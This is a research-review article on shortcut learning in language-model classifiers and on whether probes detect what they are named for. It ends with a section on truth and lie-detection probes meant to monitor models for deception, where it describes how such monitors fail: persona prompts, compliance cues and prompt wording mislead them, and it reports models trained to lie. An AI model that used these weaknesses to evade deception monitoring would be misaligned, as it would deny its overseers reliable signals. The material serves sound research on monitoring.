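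Later results do not show a consistent effect of size. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 lost 56 points when the "honestly" pattern in Yelp reviews was reversed, while the 7-billion version lost only four. On the emotion texts, the larger version lost less. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images and found that even the best ones often relied on misleading patterns. A developer therefore cannot assume that a larger model will not rely on the cues in a training set.

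### Adding contrasting examples

When the training data fits both rules, the most direct remedy is to add examples on which the rules disagree. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to edit film reviews so that a positive review became negative or the reverse, without unnecessary changes. A word that the editors leave alone then appears equally often with each label, so it no longer predicts either. Simple classifiers trained only on the original reviews treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one.

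The table compares classifiers trained on about 3,400 reviews. Each cell shows accuracy on original reviews first and on edited reviews second. The Bi-LSTM is a small neural network that reads the words in order.

| Training set | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reviews only | 85.1%, 54.3% | 80.4%, 59.6% | 90.2%, 86.1% |
| Half original, half edited | 83.7%, 87.3% | 81.5%, 92.0% | 88.5%, 95.1% |

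Training on the edited reviews also raised BERT's accuracy on new kinds of text, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts. BERT had less to gain than the simpler classifiers on the edited film reviews, probably because it had been pretrained on a wide variety of text.

Kaushik and colleagues also edited sentence pairs from SNLI. After training on 500,000 ordinary pairs, BERT was 54.3% accurate on pairs whose first sentence had been edited. It reached 64.6% after training on 8,300 pairs, about four fifths of them edited. The edited pairs evidently supplied information that the much larger ordinary dataset lacked. However, some of the gain may come from learning the editors' habits, since a BERT classifier could tell original film reviews from edited ones 77% of the time.

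The edits can also make "not" a stronger cue for one label. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that sentences with negation words were even more likely to be contradictions in the edited SNLI data than in the original. They then tested RoBERTa on pairs that contained a negation word but were not contradictions. Its accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% after training on the same number of pairs with edits.

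They use a linear model to explain the wider problem. Suppose verbs and negation both help determine the correct label, while the topic is a shortcut. If people edit only the verbs, each topic appears with both labels, so the classifier learns to ignore topic. But each negation word also appears with both labels, so the classifier learns to ignore negation too.

Editing only some of the correct features can do more harm than good. Consider a case where each feature has a variance of 1 within each label and the shortcut is as predictive as all the correct features together. Without edits, the mean squared difference between the classifier's scores and an ideal classifier's is 0.17 on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. With edits, this error depends on the edited features' share of the correct features' total strength (the sum of their squared means). It rises to 0.30 if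 the share is a quarter and falls to 0.03 if it is nine tenths.

This helps explain why contrasting examples have had mixed results. Joshi and He cite a 2020 study by Huang and colleagues in which the SNLI edits did not improve generalisation. In Joshi and He's own experiments, the edits helped on MNLI only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. The edits also raised BERT's accuracy from 59.7% to 60.2%, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

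The variety of edits in the training data seems to matter more than the number of examples. When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples but included more types of edit, accuracy on MNLI rose. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) get more variety by finding relevant natural sentences and giving them to a language model as material for its edits. They report that this improves results on new kinds of data more than other methods of adding examples do.

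### Mixing examples within a label

Some training sets already contain a few useful counterexamples, and a developer can make more of them without writing new ones. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, first train a very small model, which tends to rely on shortcuts. They treat the examples it gets wrong as the minority, on the assumption that the shortcut fails there. While training the main model, they replace the vector of each majority example with a mixture

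z = (1 − λ)x + λx′

where x is the majority example's vector, x′ is the vector of a minority example with the same label, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. If the final layer is linear, its score for the mixture is the same weighted average of the two original scores. On average, a quarter of the score comes from the minority example, so the model is under more pressure to use features that work for both.

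On three tasks with pairs of sentences, this method raised BERT's average accuracy on data where the shortcuts fail from 50.7% to 67.1%. The best earlier method reached 63.2%. Accuracy on the ordinary tests fell only slightly, from 87.8% to 87.4%. The method also raised the accuracy of a larger model, T5-3B, on HANS from 78.9% to 84.5%.

For a causal classifier, the mixtures could combine a "no" sentence about resemblance with a "no" sentence containing "prevents" or "does not cause". But the training set has to contain sentences of the second kind. The training set in the original stress example has none, and the small model's mistakes would not help find them.

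### Averaging over edited inputs

A developer who cannot retrain a model can edit its inputs instead. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that creates a version of each text for every value of a known shortcut, runs the classifier on all of them and averages the predictions. In one experiment, the classifier had to tell biographies of attorneys from those of paralegals, and the shortcut was gender. Each occupation was paired with a different gender, which accounted for 95% of its training biographies.

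Under their assumptions, the shortcut adds a fixed amount to the classifier's score z, which is the log-odds of the label:

z(text with shortcut value s) = z(relevant content) + ln [P(s | yes) / P(s | no)]

Here, the added amount is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 for one gender and −2.94 for the other. Suppose the relevant content justifies a probability of 70%, or a score of 0.85. The classifier then outputs 98% for one version of the biography and 11% for the other. Their average is 54%, whichever version came first. That is on the correct side of 50% but too far below 70%, so simple averaging ranks texts well without giving accurate probabilities. Matton and colleagues therefore also developed a weighted average and a procedure for deciding when to use it.

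They tested the method with the training pattern reversed. The values below are AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. In the second task, models judged whether a mathematical solution was correct, and the shortcut was a stated opinion about the solution. The fine-tuned models in the table learned to predict both the whole text and the label.

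| Task and model | Original input | Averaged over edits | Fine-tuned on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, fine-tuned | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Mathematics, fine-tuned | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 |
| Occupation, no fine-tuning | 0.762 | 0.792 | – |
| Mathematics, no fine-tuning | 0.113 | 0.609 | – |

The 0.113 for mathematics shows that models can rely heavily on a cue even without training on the task. When misleading opinions were attached, they usually scored wrong solutions higher than correct ones.

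The method works only if the tester knows the shortcut and can change it without changing the correct label. With a causal classifier, this is possible for some shortcuts but not others. If the classifier accepts "Smoking causes cancer" partly because of the nouns, the tester could average its predictions over sentences with other nouns. But replacing "causes" with "prevents" changes the correct label, so averaging over those two verbs would erase the difference the classifier is supposed to detect.

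### Holding out a whole family of contrasts

If a classifier passes a test with the same kinds of contrast it saw in training, it may only have learned a longer list of cues. The decisive control is to leave one kind of contrast out of training entirely and test on it. For example, a developer could train on "does not cause" and test on sentences like "B happened despite A". The earlier experiments that retrained classifiers on causal denials and on false argument pairs did not include this control.

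Joshi and He did include it, for several types of edit. One of their datasets, BoolQ, consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 9,427 examples each time and varied only the type of edit among them. A useful measure of how far learning carries over is

T = (h − b) / (c − b)

where b is the accuracy on the held-out family after ordinary training, h is the accuracy after training on a different family, and c is the accuracy after training on the tested family itself. T is 0% if the other family did not help and 100% if it helped as much as direct training.

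| Tested on | Trained on | b | h | c | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Replaced words | 62.6% | 64.3% | 72.9% | 17% |
| Replaced words | Negation | 65.8% | 63.2% | 77.4% | −23% |
| Replaced words | Replaced phrases | 65.8% | 72.3% | 77.4% | 56% |

Training on negation raised accuracy on negation by 10 points and slightly reduced it on replaced words. The 1.7-point gain in the first row could be chance, because accuracy varies between training runs. Training on replaced phrases helped more with replaced words, but the two families overlap. On SNLI, training on inserted words lowered accuracy on negation from 69.3% to 55.0%.

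These results come from a 2019 model, but newer models sometimes carry what they learn over to cases missing from their training data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* found that training on artificial counterexamples improved models' answers on misleading patterns they had not seen, though their overall performance fell. In the experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, when one of the two missing combinations of features was added to the training set, the model usually handled the other correctly too. It tended to fail when the unwanted feature was much stronger than the intended one.

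For a causal classifier, the held-out family needs "yes" sentences as well as "no" sentences, because a classifier that had memorised "causes" would label every sentence without that word "no". Each family in the table therefore has both labels, in similar wording.

| Family | Correct label "no" | Correct label "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Negated verb | "Stress does not cause insomnia" | "Stress does cause insomnia" |
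| Judgement on a claim | "It is a myth that stress causes insomnia" | "It is a fact that stress causes insomnia" |
| Opposite verb | "Stress prevents insomnia" | "Stress triggers insomnia" |
| Connective | "Insomnia set in despite the silence" | "Insomnia set in because of the silence" |

The developer trains on three families, tests on the fourth and repeats this until each family has been held out. The training sets should be equally large, because otherwise a difference in results could come from the number of examples. Several runs with different random seeds are also necessary, because the standard deviation between runs was as high as five points in Joshi and He's experiments.

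The held-out family also has to be far from the others in wording. "Never causes" is close to "does not cause", so a classifier that has learned only words close to "not" could still reject it.

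## Can looking inside the model answer the question?

Behavioural tests compare the labels a classifier gives to different texts. A tester with access to the model can also examine its activations, the numbers each layer computes while processing a text. The usual method is to keep the model's weights fixed and train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from these activations, such as whether a word is a verb.

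For the stress classifier, the tester would run several hundred sentences through the model, record the vector h that one layer produces for each, and label each sentence by whether it asserts the causal link. A linear probe then learns a weighted sum of the numbers in h that separates the two groups. If the probe does well on new sentences, the layer contains information that a linear score can use to predict the label.

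However, a probe trained on sentences without near-antonyms or denials can succeed just by learning words close to the cues, as the classifier it examines can. The tester might then conclude that the model represents causation when the probe has found only a group of similar verbs.

### Control tasks

A probe can also memorise individual words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that learns to label the embedding of "walk" as a verb, without using the word's role in the sentence. (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies a method from 2019 to this problem.)

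That method comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, and it measures how easily a probe can memorise words:

1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random label from the real task. "Walk" might become an adverb.
2. Relabel all the texts, so that each word has its random label wherever it occurs.
3. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and measure its accuracy on other texts.

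The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe has to learn them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. They tested probes for 45 parts of speech on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
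| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network could memorise almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

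*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks remove the ambiguity of real language by giving each word one fixed label, which can make the task rather trivial. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes were substantially less accurate on a control task when they read a random model instead of a trained one. The control score therefore depends on the model's vectors as well as on the probe, and low selectivity may partly mean that the vectors make words easy to identify. Control tasks are still used, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) presents them as a baseline for judging probes.

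For relations, control tasks are also limited because they measure lexical memorisation, not neighbourhood learning. "Causes" and "triggers" will often get different random labels, so a probe that can learn only broad regions does badly on the control task. Its selectivity is then high, even if it accepts "prevents" along with "causes". On a lexical split, the control task doesn't help, since nothing in training predicts the random label of a new word.

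One possible adaptation is to give random labels to whole groups of neighbouring verbs and test the probe on unseen verbs from the same groups. High accuracy would show that the probe can easily learn regions. Running a near-antonym test on the probe itself is simpler, though.

### When the category is new

*On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues, 2020) used a lexical split to test whether BERT represents hypernymy. The word pairs came from nine categories, including birds, vehicles and buildings. Each word appeared in its own Wikipedia sentence, and the probe received BERT's vectors for the two words, along with the vectors' difference and products. Half of the pairs had the wrong category, but always one of a similar kind, such as "skyscraper" with "vehicle" instead of "building".

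The researchers tested the probe on new instances of categories from the training set and then on pairs in which both words were new. They also tried static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence, and a probe that received only the category.

| Input to the probe | New instance, known category | Both words new |
|---|---|---|
| BERT vectors for both words | 92.8% | 58.5% |
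| Best static embeddings for both words | 62.5% | 58.2% |
| BERT vector for the category only | 48.4% | 47.5% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The bottom row shows that, with known categories, the probe must have used both words. It did not succeed just by recognising typical categories, as the word-pair classifiers of 2015 had done.

The probe may still have learned something much narrower than hypernymy, such as which region of BERT's vector space contains birds. It could then accept "bird" for any word in that region, which would work for a new bird but not for a new category. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that the probe had found no systematic hypernymy function in BERT's vectors. They did not measure distances between the words, so the explanation by regions is a conjecture.

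The low score on new categories does not prove that BERT lacks the information. With only nine categories, the probe had very few examples from which to learn what categories have in common. A larger training set might have produced a better probe from the same vectors.

### Two studies of antonyms in the same model

Two studies from 2026 probed Llama 3.1 8B for antonymy and got very different scores. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp took 1,000 word pairs from WordNet for each of five classes: synonyms, antonyms, hypernyms, hyponyms (hypernym pairs in the opposite direction) and unrelated words. They put each pair into three neutral sentences, such as "Consider A and B together", and averaged the model's vectors over all the words in each sentence. They then trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the class. No word appeared in both the training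 and test pairs.

Guessing would be right 20% of the time. In the best layer for each class, the probe correctly labelled 98% of antonyms, 93% of unrelated pairs, 84% of hyponyms, 75% of hypernyms and 74% of synonyms. Choosing the best layer on the test data inflates these figures a little, but the probe still averaged 91% on antonyms across all layers. In the much smaller GPT-2, it correctly labelled 73% of antonyms in the best layer.

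When Diera and Scherp used cosine similarity to compare the words without their surrounding sentences, Llama's middle layers gave nearly the same similarity for every kind of pair, and the last layer showed only a slight difference. The information about antonymy was therefore in particular directions that a linear probe could find but that the overall angle between vectors did not reveal.

The scores were far lower in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took nouns from articles in which people had marked each word's WordNet sense, and used only pairs whose words came from different sentences. Their probe computed a bilinear score xᵀW_r y from the two words' last-layer vectors, with a separate table of weights W_r for each of six relations and for unrelated pairs, and chose the category with the highest score. To measure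 how well the probe could do without information about the words, they trained it again on random vectors and subtracted the resulting F1 score from the original one.

After this subtraction, the F1 scores for antonymy were 0.15 for Llama, 0.07 for ModernBERT, 0.04 for LLaDA (a language model of a different type) and 0.16 for static embeddings. Llama scored 0.10 for synonymy and 0.25 for hypernymy. Only unrelated pairs were moderately easy to recognise, at 0.46.

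### What could explain the gap?

The two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the two words | Same sentence | Different sentences |
| Input to the probe | One average vector per sentence | One vector per word |
| Type of probe | Linear | Bilinear |
| Parts of speech | Nouns, verbs and adjectives | Nouns |
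| Distinct antonym pairs | 1,000 | 137 |
| Share of antonyms in the data | 20% | 3.5% |
| Score | Accuracy | F1 minus control score |

Subtracting the control score explains little of why the antonymy scores are low. Even without the subtraction, the three language models scored only 0.12 to 0.15, and Llama scored 0.15 either way. The subtraction matters more for common relations, and lowered Llama's hypernymy score from 0.49 to 0.25.

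The low share of antonyms matters more, but it cannot explain the whole gap. A probe might find 98% of antonyms and wrongly label 5% of all other pairs as antonyms. Its F1 score would be 0.90 if antonyms made up 20% of the data. With a share of 3.5%, the pairs wrongly labeled as antonyms would outnumber the real ones, and the score would fall to 0.58. It would fall to 0.15 only if the probe mislabeled about 40% of the other pairs.

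Putting both words in one sentence probably makes a large difference, because the model can compare them in its own layers and the probe only has to read the result. When the words are in separate sentences, the model never processes them together, so the probe has to work out the relation from two vectors. The proof that linear scores cannot compare two words applies to neither study, because Llama combines the words in one study and the bilinear probe combines them in the other. But a single bilinear score is a much simpler way to compare words than 32 layers of a language model. Neither study varied only this part of the design, so the size of its effect is unknown.

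The small number of antonym pairs is another likely cause. Cao and colleagues divided the vocabulary into four parts, trained on three and tested on the fourth. If the words of the 137 pairs were spread evenly, about 77 pairs (9/16) would have had both words in the training vocabulary, and about nine would have had both in the test vocabulary. The 95,066 antonym examples repeated the same pairs in different sentences. For Llama's vectors of 4,096 numbers, W_r contains 16.8 million weights per relation, so the probe could easily have memorised the training pairs without learning what antonyms have in common.

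The result for static embeddings is consistent with this. Their vectors have 300 numbers, so W_r has only 90,000 weights, and they scored slightly higher on antonymy than Llama did. Cao and colleagues offer a different explanation, that antonymy depends strongly on the particular words and static embeddings contain rich information about them. A test with smaller probes or more antonym pairs could help decide between the two explanations.

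The 98% score could also come partly from shortcuts, such as part of speech. WordNet records no hypernyms for adjectives, so a probe could rule out two of the five classes for any adjective pair in Diera and Scherp's data, leaving only synonym, antonym and unrelated. But adjectives made up only 11% of the dataset, or about 550 pairs. Even if all of them were antonyms, they would account for little more than half of the 1,000 antonym pairs, so part of speech alone could not produce 98% accuracy.

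A probe could also rely on prefixes. Many antonym pairs in WordNet consist of a word and the same word with a negative prefix, such as "happy" and "unhappy". A probe that detected a shared stem and "un-" could recognise these pairs without representing opposition in general. A lexical split does not prevent this, because "unhappy" can be in the training set and "unfair" in the test set. Neither study tested this, but a tester could do so by reporting accuracy separately for pairs with no shared stem, such as "hot" and "cold".

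The probes also became less accurate when the wording changed. When Diera and Scherp tested them on sentences of the form "A occurs with B", a form not used in training, their average accuracy over all layers and relations fell from 72% to 47%. With only the two words, it was 55%. Accuracy fell much less in the best layers, so the information was often still there, but most of the probes had adjusted to the sentences they were trained on.

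Both studies found that the models represent the direction of a relation less well than the relation itself. Diera and Scherp reversed the order of the words in Llama's test pairs, which turns a hypernym pair into a hyponym pair. Accuracy fell from 88% to 81% for pairs that were originally hypernyms and from 89% to 65% for pairs that were originally hyponyms. Cao and colleagues counted a pair as correct only if the probe labelled it correctly in both orders. The probe did this for 25% of hypernym pairs in Llama before the researchers subtracted the control score.

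We can't predict from either study how a causal classifier will treat "prevents", because separating verbs like "causes" from verbs like "prevents" is easier than recognising every kind of opposite. A more relevant probe would be trained on several verbs of both kinds in ordinary causal sentences and tested on other verbs.

### Changing the activations

A probe can show that a layer contains information, but not that later layers use it. Researchers test whether they do by changing the activations and observing what happens.

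Diera and Scherp used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 32,768 features. They trained a probe on these features and selected the ones with the largest weights for each relation, using 256 per relation for Llama. They then either set the selected features to zero in pairs that had the relation or copied them into unrelated pairs.

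| Relation | Increase in the label after adding its features | Pairs that lost the label after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 79 points | 62% |
| Hyponymy | 75 points | 41% |
| Hypernymy | 69 points | 35% |
| Synonymy | 66 points | 24% |

Random features had less than a tenth of the effect. However, the labels in the table are the probe's, not Llama's. A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the features, so setting feature fᵢ to zero removes its contribution wᵢfᵢ. Since Diera and Scherp had picked the features with the largest weights, a change in the probe's labels is unsurprising, though it was not guaranteed, as the effects in GPT-2 were small. The experiment shows which features the probe relies on, but the researchers did not measure what Llama itself would have written and make no claim about the model's outputs.

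Other work has found relation features that do affect the output. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped features that were active together when models answered questions about relations such as a country's capital. Removing a group changed the answers predictably, and strengthening it produced answers that fitted a different relation or country. So language models can use internal features for relations, but this does not show that they use the antonymy features in the same way.

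### Finding a shortcut and switching it off

A researcher can look for the shortcut instead of the relation. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews after planting one actor's name in some positive reviews and another actor's name in some negative ones. About 70 of the 24,862 training reviews, or 0.3%, contained a planted name. Even so, the classifier was on average 33 points less accurate on reviews where the name suggested the wrong label than on the same reviews with their original names.

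To find the parts of the model responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching:

1. Run the classifier on a positive review that mentions the "negative" actor.
2. Run it on the same review with a random name of the same length, and store the activations.
3. Run the first version again, but replace the activations of one component with the stored ones.

If this changes the difference between the scores for "positive" and "negative", the component carries some of the name's influence. The largest effects came from a few attention heads in the last layers, especially one in layer 11. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. These heads paid more attention to the planted names than to random ones and passed on a signal for one of the labels. They got their information about the name from earlier components, mainly in the first layer.

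To test this account, the researchers took reviews with random names and inserted only this path's activations from the versions naming the "negative" actor. This reproduced 57% of the actor's effect on accuracy for positive reviews and 69% for negative ones, so the path explains much of the shortcut but not all.

They then switched the heads off. Misleading names now lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, while accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than a point. Most of the remaining drop came from negative reviews that mentioned the "positive" actor. Accuracy on those reviews was still 11 points lower than with the original names.

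This is stronger evidence than a probe alone can give, because the intervention changed the classifier's own labels. However, it covers only one kind of shortcut in a small model from 2019. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn that later heads can compensate for disabled ones. They did not test names similar to the planted ones, so the result concerns lexical memorisation, not neighbourhood learning.

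Like removing concepts from embeddings, this repair would be risky for a causal classifier, because switching off the heads that respond to "causes" could also remove its ability to recognise causal claims. Path patching could still help locate the problem. For example, replacing activations from a sentence containing "causes" with those from the same sentence containing "prevents" would show where in the network the difference between the verbs stops affecting the label.

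### Information that the classifier does not use

The made-up embeddings for "causes" (0.95, 0.32, 0) and "prevents" (0.95, −0.32, 0) also show that a probe can detect information that a classifier's labels don't depend on. A probe can separate the two perfectly by the sign of the second number. The classifier trained only on "causes" and "resembles" gave them 95% and 91%. If a tester sets the second number to zero, both get 93%, and the labels stay the same.

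The same kind of test works on real models. If u is the direction that a probe has learned, scaled to length 1, then

h′ = h − (u · h)u

removes that direction from an activation vector h and leaves the rest unchanged. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) applied this to models that solve Sudoku and maze puzzles. Probes could read many properties of the puzzles from the activations, but removing their directions affected the models' behaviour about as little as removing random ones. A small effect does not prove that a model ignores a property, because other directions may contain the same information. But it does mean that the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model relies on the direction it found.

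Probes for truth can also rely on features that have little effect on the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that removing features important to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe.

In *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025) fine-tuned BERT on up to 16,000 sentence pairs from MNLI and tested it on HANS, where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. The classifier's answers were at chance level, but a linear probe on its second-to-last layer was 72% accurate on HANS, up from 61% before fine-tuning. Training had apparently made useful information easier to extract while also teaching the classifier a rule that didn't use it.

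The 72% should be treated with some caution because the probe trained on labelled HANS examples, which were generated from templates, and it may have learned cues specific to those templates. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux also tried a probe that uses no labels and looks for a direction that gives opposite values to a "yes" and a "no" answer to the same question. That probe stayed close to chance on HANS, so at least some of the labelled probe's success may depend on what it learned from the labels.

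If a classifier accepts "prevents", a probe can still help the developer choose a remedy. The probe should be trained on some verbs of each kind and tested on others, using the vectors that enter the final layer. If it separates the unseen verbs, retraining the final layer on contrasting examples may be enough. If it fails, the developer can try an earlier layer or fine-tune the whole model on such examples. When Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux trained BERT on equal numbers of MNLI and HANS examples, the labelled probe's accuracy on HANS rose to about its level on MNLI, and the classifier's answers also improved substantially.

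## Do probes for truth and lying detect what they are named for?

Truth and lying are relations too. A statement is true if it matches the world, and a speaker lies by asserting something they believe is false. Researchers train probes on language models' activations to detect one or the other, often to monitor models for deception. Such a probe can fail in the same way as a causal classifier. If every lie in its training texts follows an instruction to be dishonest, a probe that detects only the instruction will score perfectly on similar texts.

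Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. Under a common working definition, a model believes the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages a different one. This definition is harder to apply when a model plays a role, because the role's beliefs can differ from the model's usual answers.

| Output | False? | Contradicts the model's usual answer? | Contradicts the active role's belief? |
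|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant told to lie: "The Earth is flat" | yes | yes | yes |
| Assistant repeating an error it learned in training | yes | no | no |
| Flat-earther role: "The Earth is flat" | yes | yes | no |
| Flat-earther role: "The Earth is round" | no | no | yes |

If a probe's training set contains only honest answers and lies like the one in the first row, all three labels match on every example, so the probe could learn any of them.

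### Negated statements

In 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained truth probes on LLaMA 30B with affirmative statements about topics such as animals and cities. On the last layer, a probe was 83% accurate on scientific facts, a topic it had not been trained on. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it was only 41% accurate, worse than guessing. A probe that ignored "not" would give each negated statement the same label as its affirmative version and be right about 17% of the time. The word therefore affected the probe's labels but did not reliably reverse them, even though negating a statement reverses its truth.

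Levinstein and Herrmann then trained on all the affirmative statements, including the scientific facts, and added 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on negated facts rose only to 53%. The negated statements made up about 3% of this training set, so classifying them correctly would have improved the probe's overall fit only slightly.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes on both affirmative and negated versions of statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, responded directly to the negation failure in 2024. Their explanation is that a probe trained on affirmative statements mixes two directions. In simplified form, let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Truth then shifts the activations by

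t g + t p q

where g is a general truth direction and q is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation. True and false affirmative statements differ along g + q, so a probe trained only on them scores texts in that direction. In negated statements, g and q point to opposite labels, and the longer one determines the ranking, as in the earlier calculation for denials with "causes". If q is longer than g, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. With equal numbers of both kinds in training, the q terms cancel, and the probe scores along g alone. A classifier built on this idea was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on more complex lies.

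Negation is only one of many features that could accompany truth. Levinstein and Herrmann also pointed out that a probe could detect whether a statement is commonly believed or appears in textbooks, rather than whether it is true. Ordinary training statements would not reveal the difference.

### Personas with false beliefs

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They wrote prompts for 15 personas with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of Star Trek's Federation. Three language models answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions, once as a normal assistant and once as a persona. The models answered correctly as the assistant and falsely as the persona. The researchers count the false answers as lies because they contradict what the assistant normally says.

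The study tested eight earlier probes, a chat-adapted version of one of them, and a new probe. In one test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising persona prompts. In another, both answers followed the same persona prompt. A separate compliance test checked whether a probe ranked a true answer that disobeyed the prompt above a false answer that obeyed it. For example, when the prompt demands an answer in square brackets, the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]" as the answer to 7 + 6.

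The table gives each probe's AUROC for ranking correct answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe was trained to separate | Each answer with its own prompt | Both with the persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, including negated ones | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
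| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and deceptive characters in role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Honest and deceptive replies, read at the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
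| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Two probes that did well in the first test fell below chance once the prompt no longer gave away the label. In the compliance test, the probe trained on affirmative and negated statements ranked the wrong but compliant answer higher in 93% of comparisons. Including negated statements in its training had removed one correlate of truth, but not compliance. The only earlier probe to pass the compliance test ranked answers the wrong way round in the first test.

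The new probe's training data add questions where the prompt requires the wrong answer but the label is still based on the facts, so its perfect compliance score is unsurprising, as the researchers acknowledge. The persona results are more informative because the training data contained no personas. The new probe scored at least 0.900 across all three models.

One result does not fit the compliance explanation. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect in the compliance test but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues suspect that there are other correlates nobody has identified. Alternatively, the probe may track the beliefs of the role the model is playing, in which case it is right not to flag the model when it plays a flat-earther and says the Earth is flat.

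### Detecting lies where there are none

Researchers train many deception probes to tell whether a response follows an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be deceptive, using the same response in both cases. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) tested whether this training requires any lies.

In Jayabahu's game, the prompt states a secret number, 0 or 1, and instructs the model to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu inserted responses that named neither number, so none of them could be a lie. Probes still separated the two instructions, with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000. The AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.95 on new rounds of the game with new wordings of the instructions, though those probes also had fewer training examples. A high score at telling the instructions apart is therefore no evidence that a probe detects lies, though it doesn't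 prove that the probe would miss real ones.

If the model writes its own answers, the instruction and the lie can come apart. With equal numbers of both instructions, the share of rival trials on which "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" have the same value is

γ = ½ [(1 − d_h) + d_d]

where d_h and d_d are the model's rates of lying under the honest and the deceptive instruction. Llama 3.1 8B lied in 11.8% and 68.8% of these trials, so the labels agreed in 78.5%. The other 21.5% can show which label a probe follows. If the model always obeys, γ is 1 and no amount of such data can separate the two.

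The same ambiguity can make a model look as if it no longer represents the truth. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on rivals, because with allies the true number is also the number to report. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. It had about twice as many training examples and may have detected a copy of the number in the prompt, but the model clearly still encoded the true number.

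### One probe or several?

The wording of the system prompts used to create a probe's training data has a large effect on what the probe learns. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the system prompts for the honest and deceptive conditions, the facts in the responses, the layer and the choice of tokens. The system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the system prompts explained 71.0%.

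These are the prompts used to train the probe, not those in the conversations it later monitors. The percentages also depend on the range of options the researchers tried. They tested only three layers of Gemma, for instance, and a wider range might have made the choice of layer matter more.

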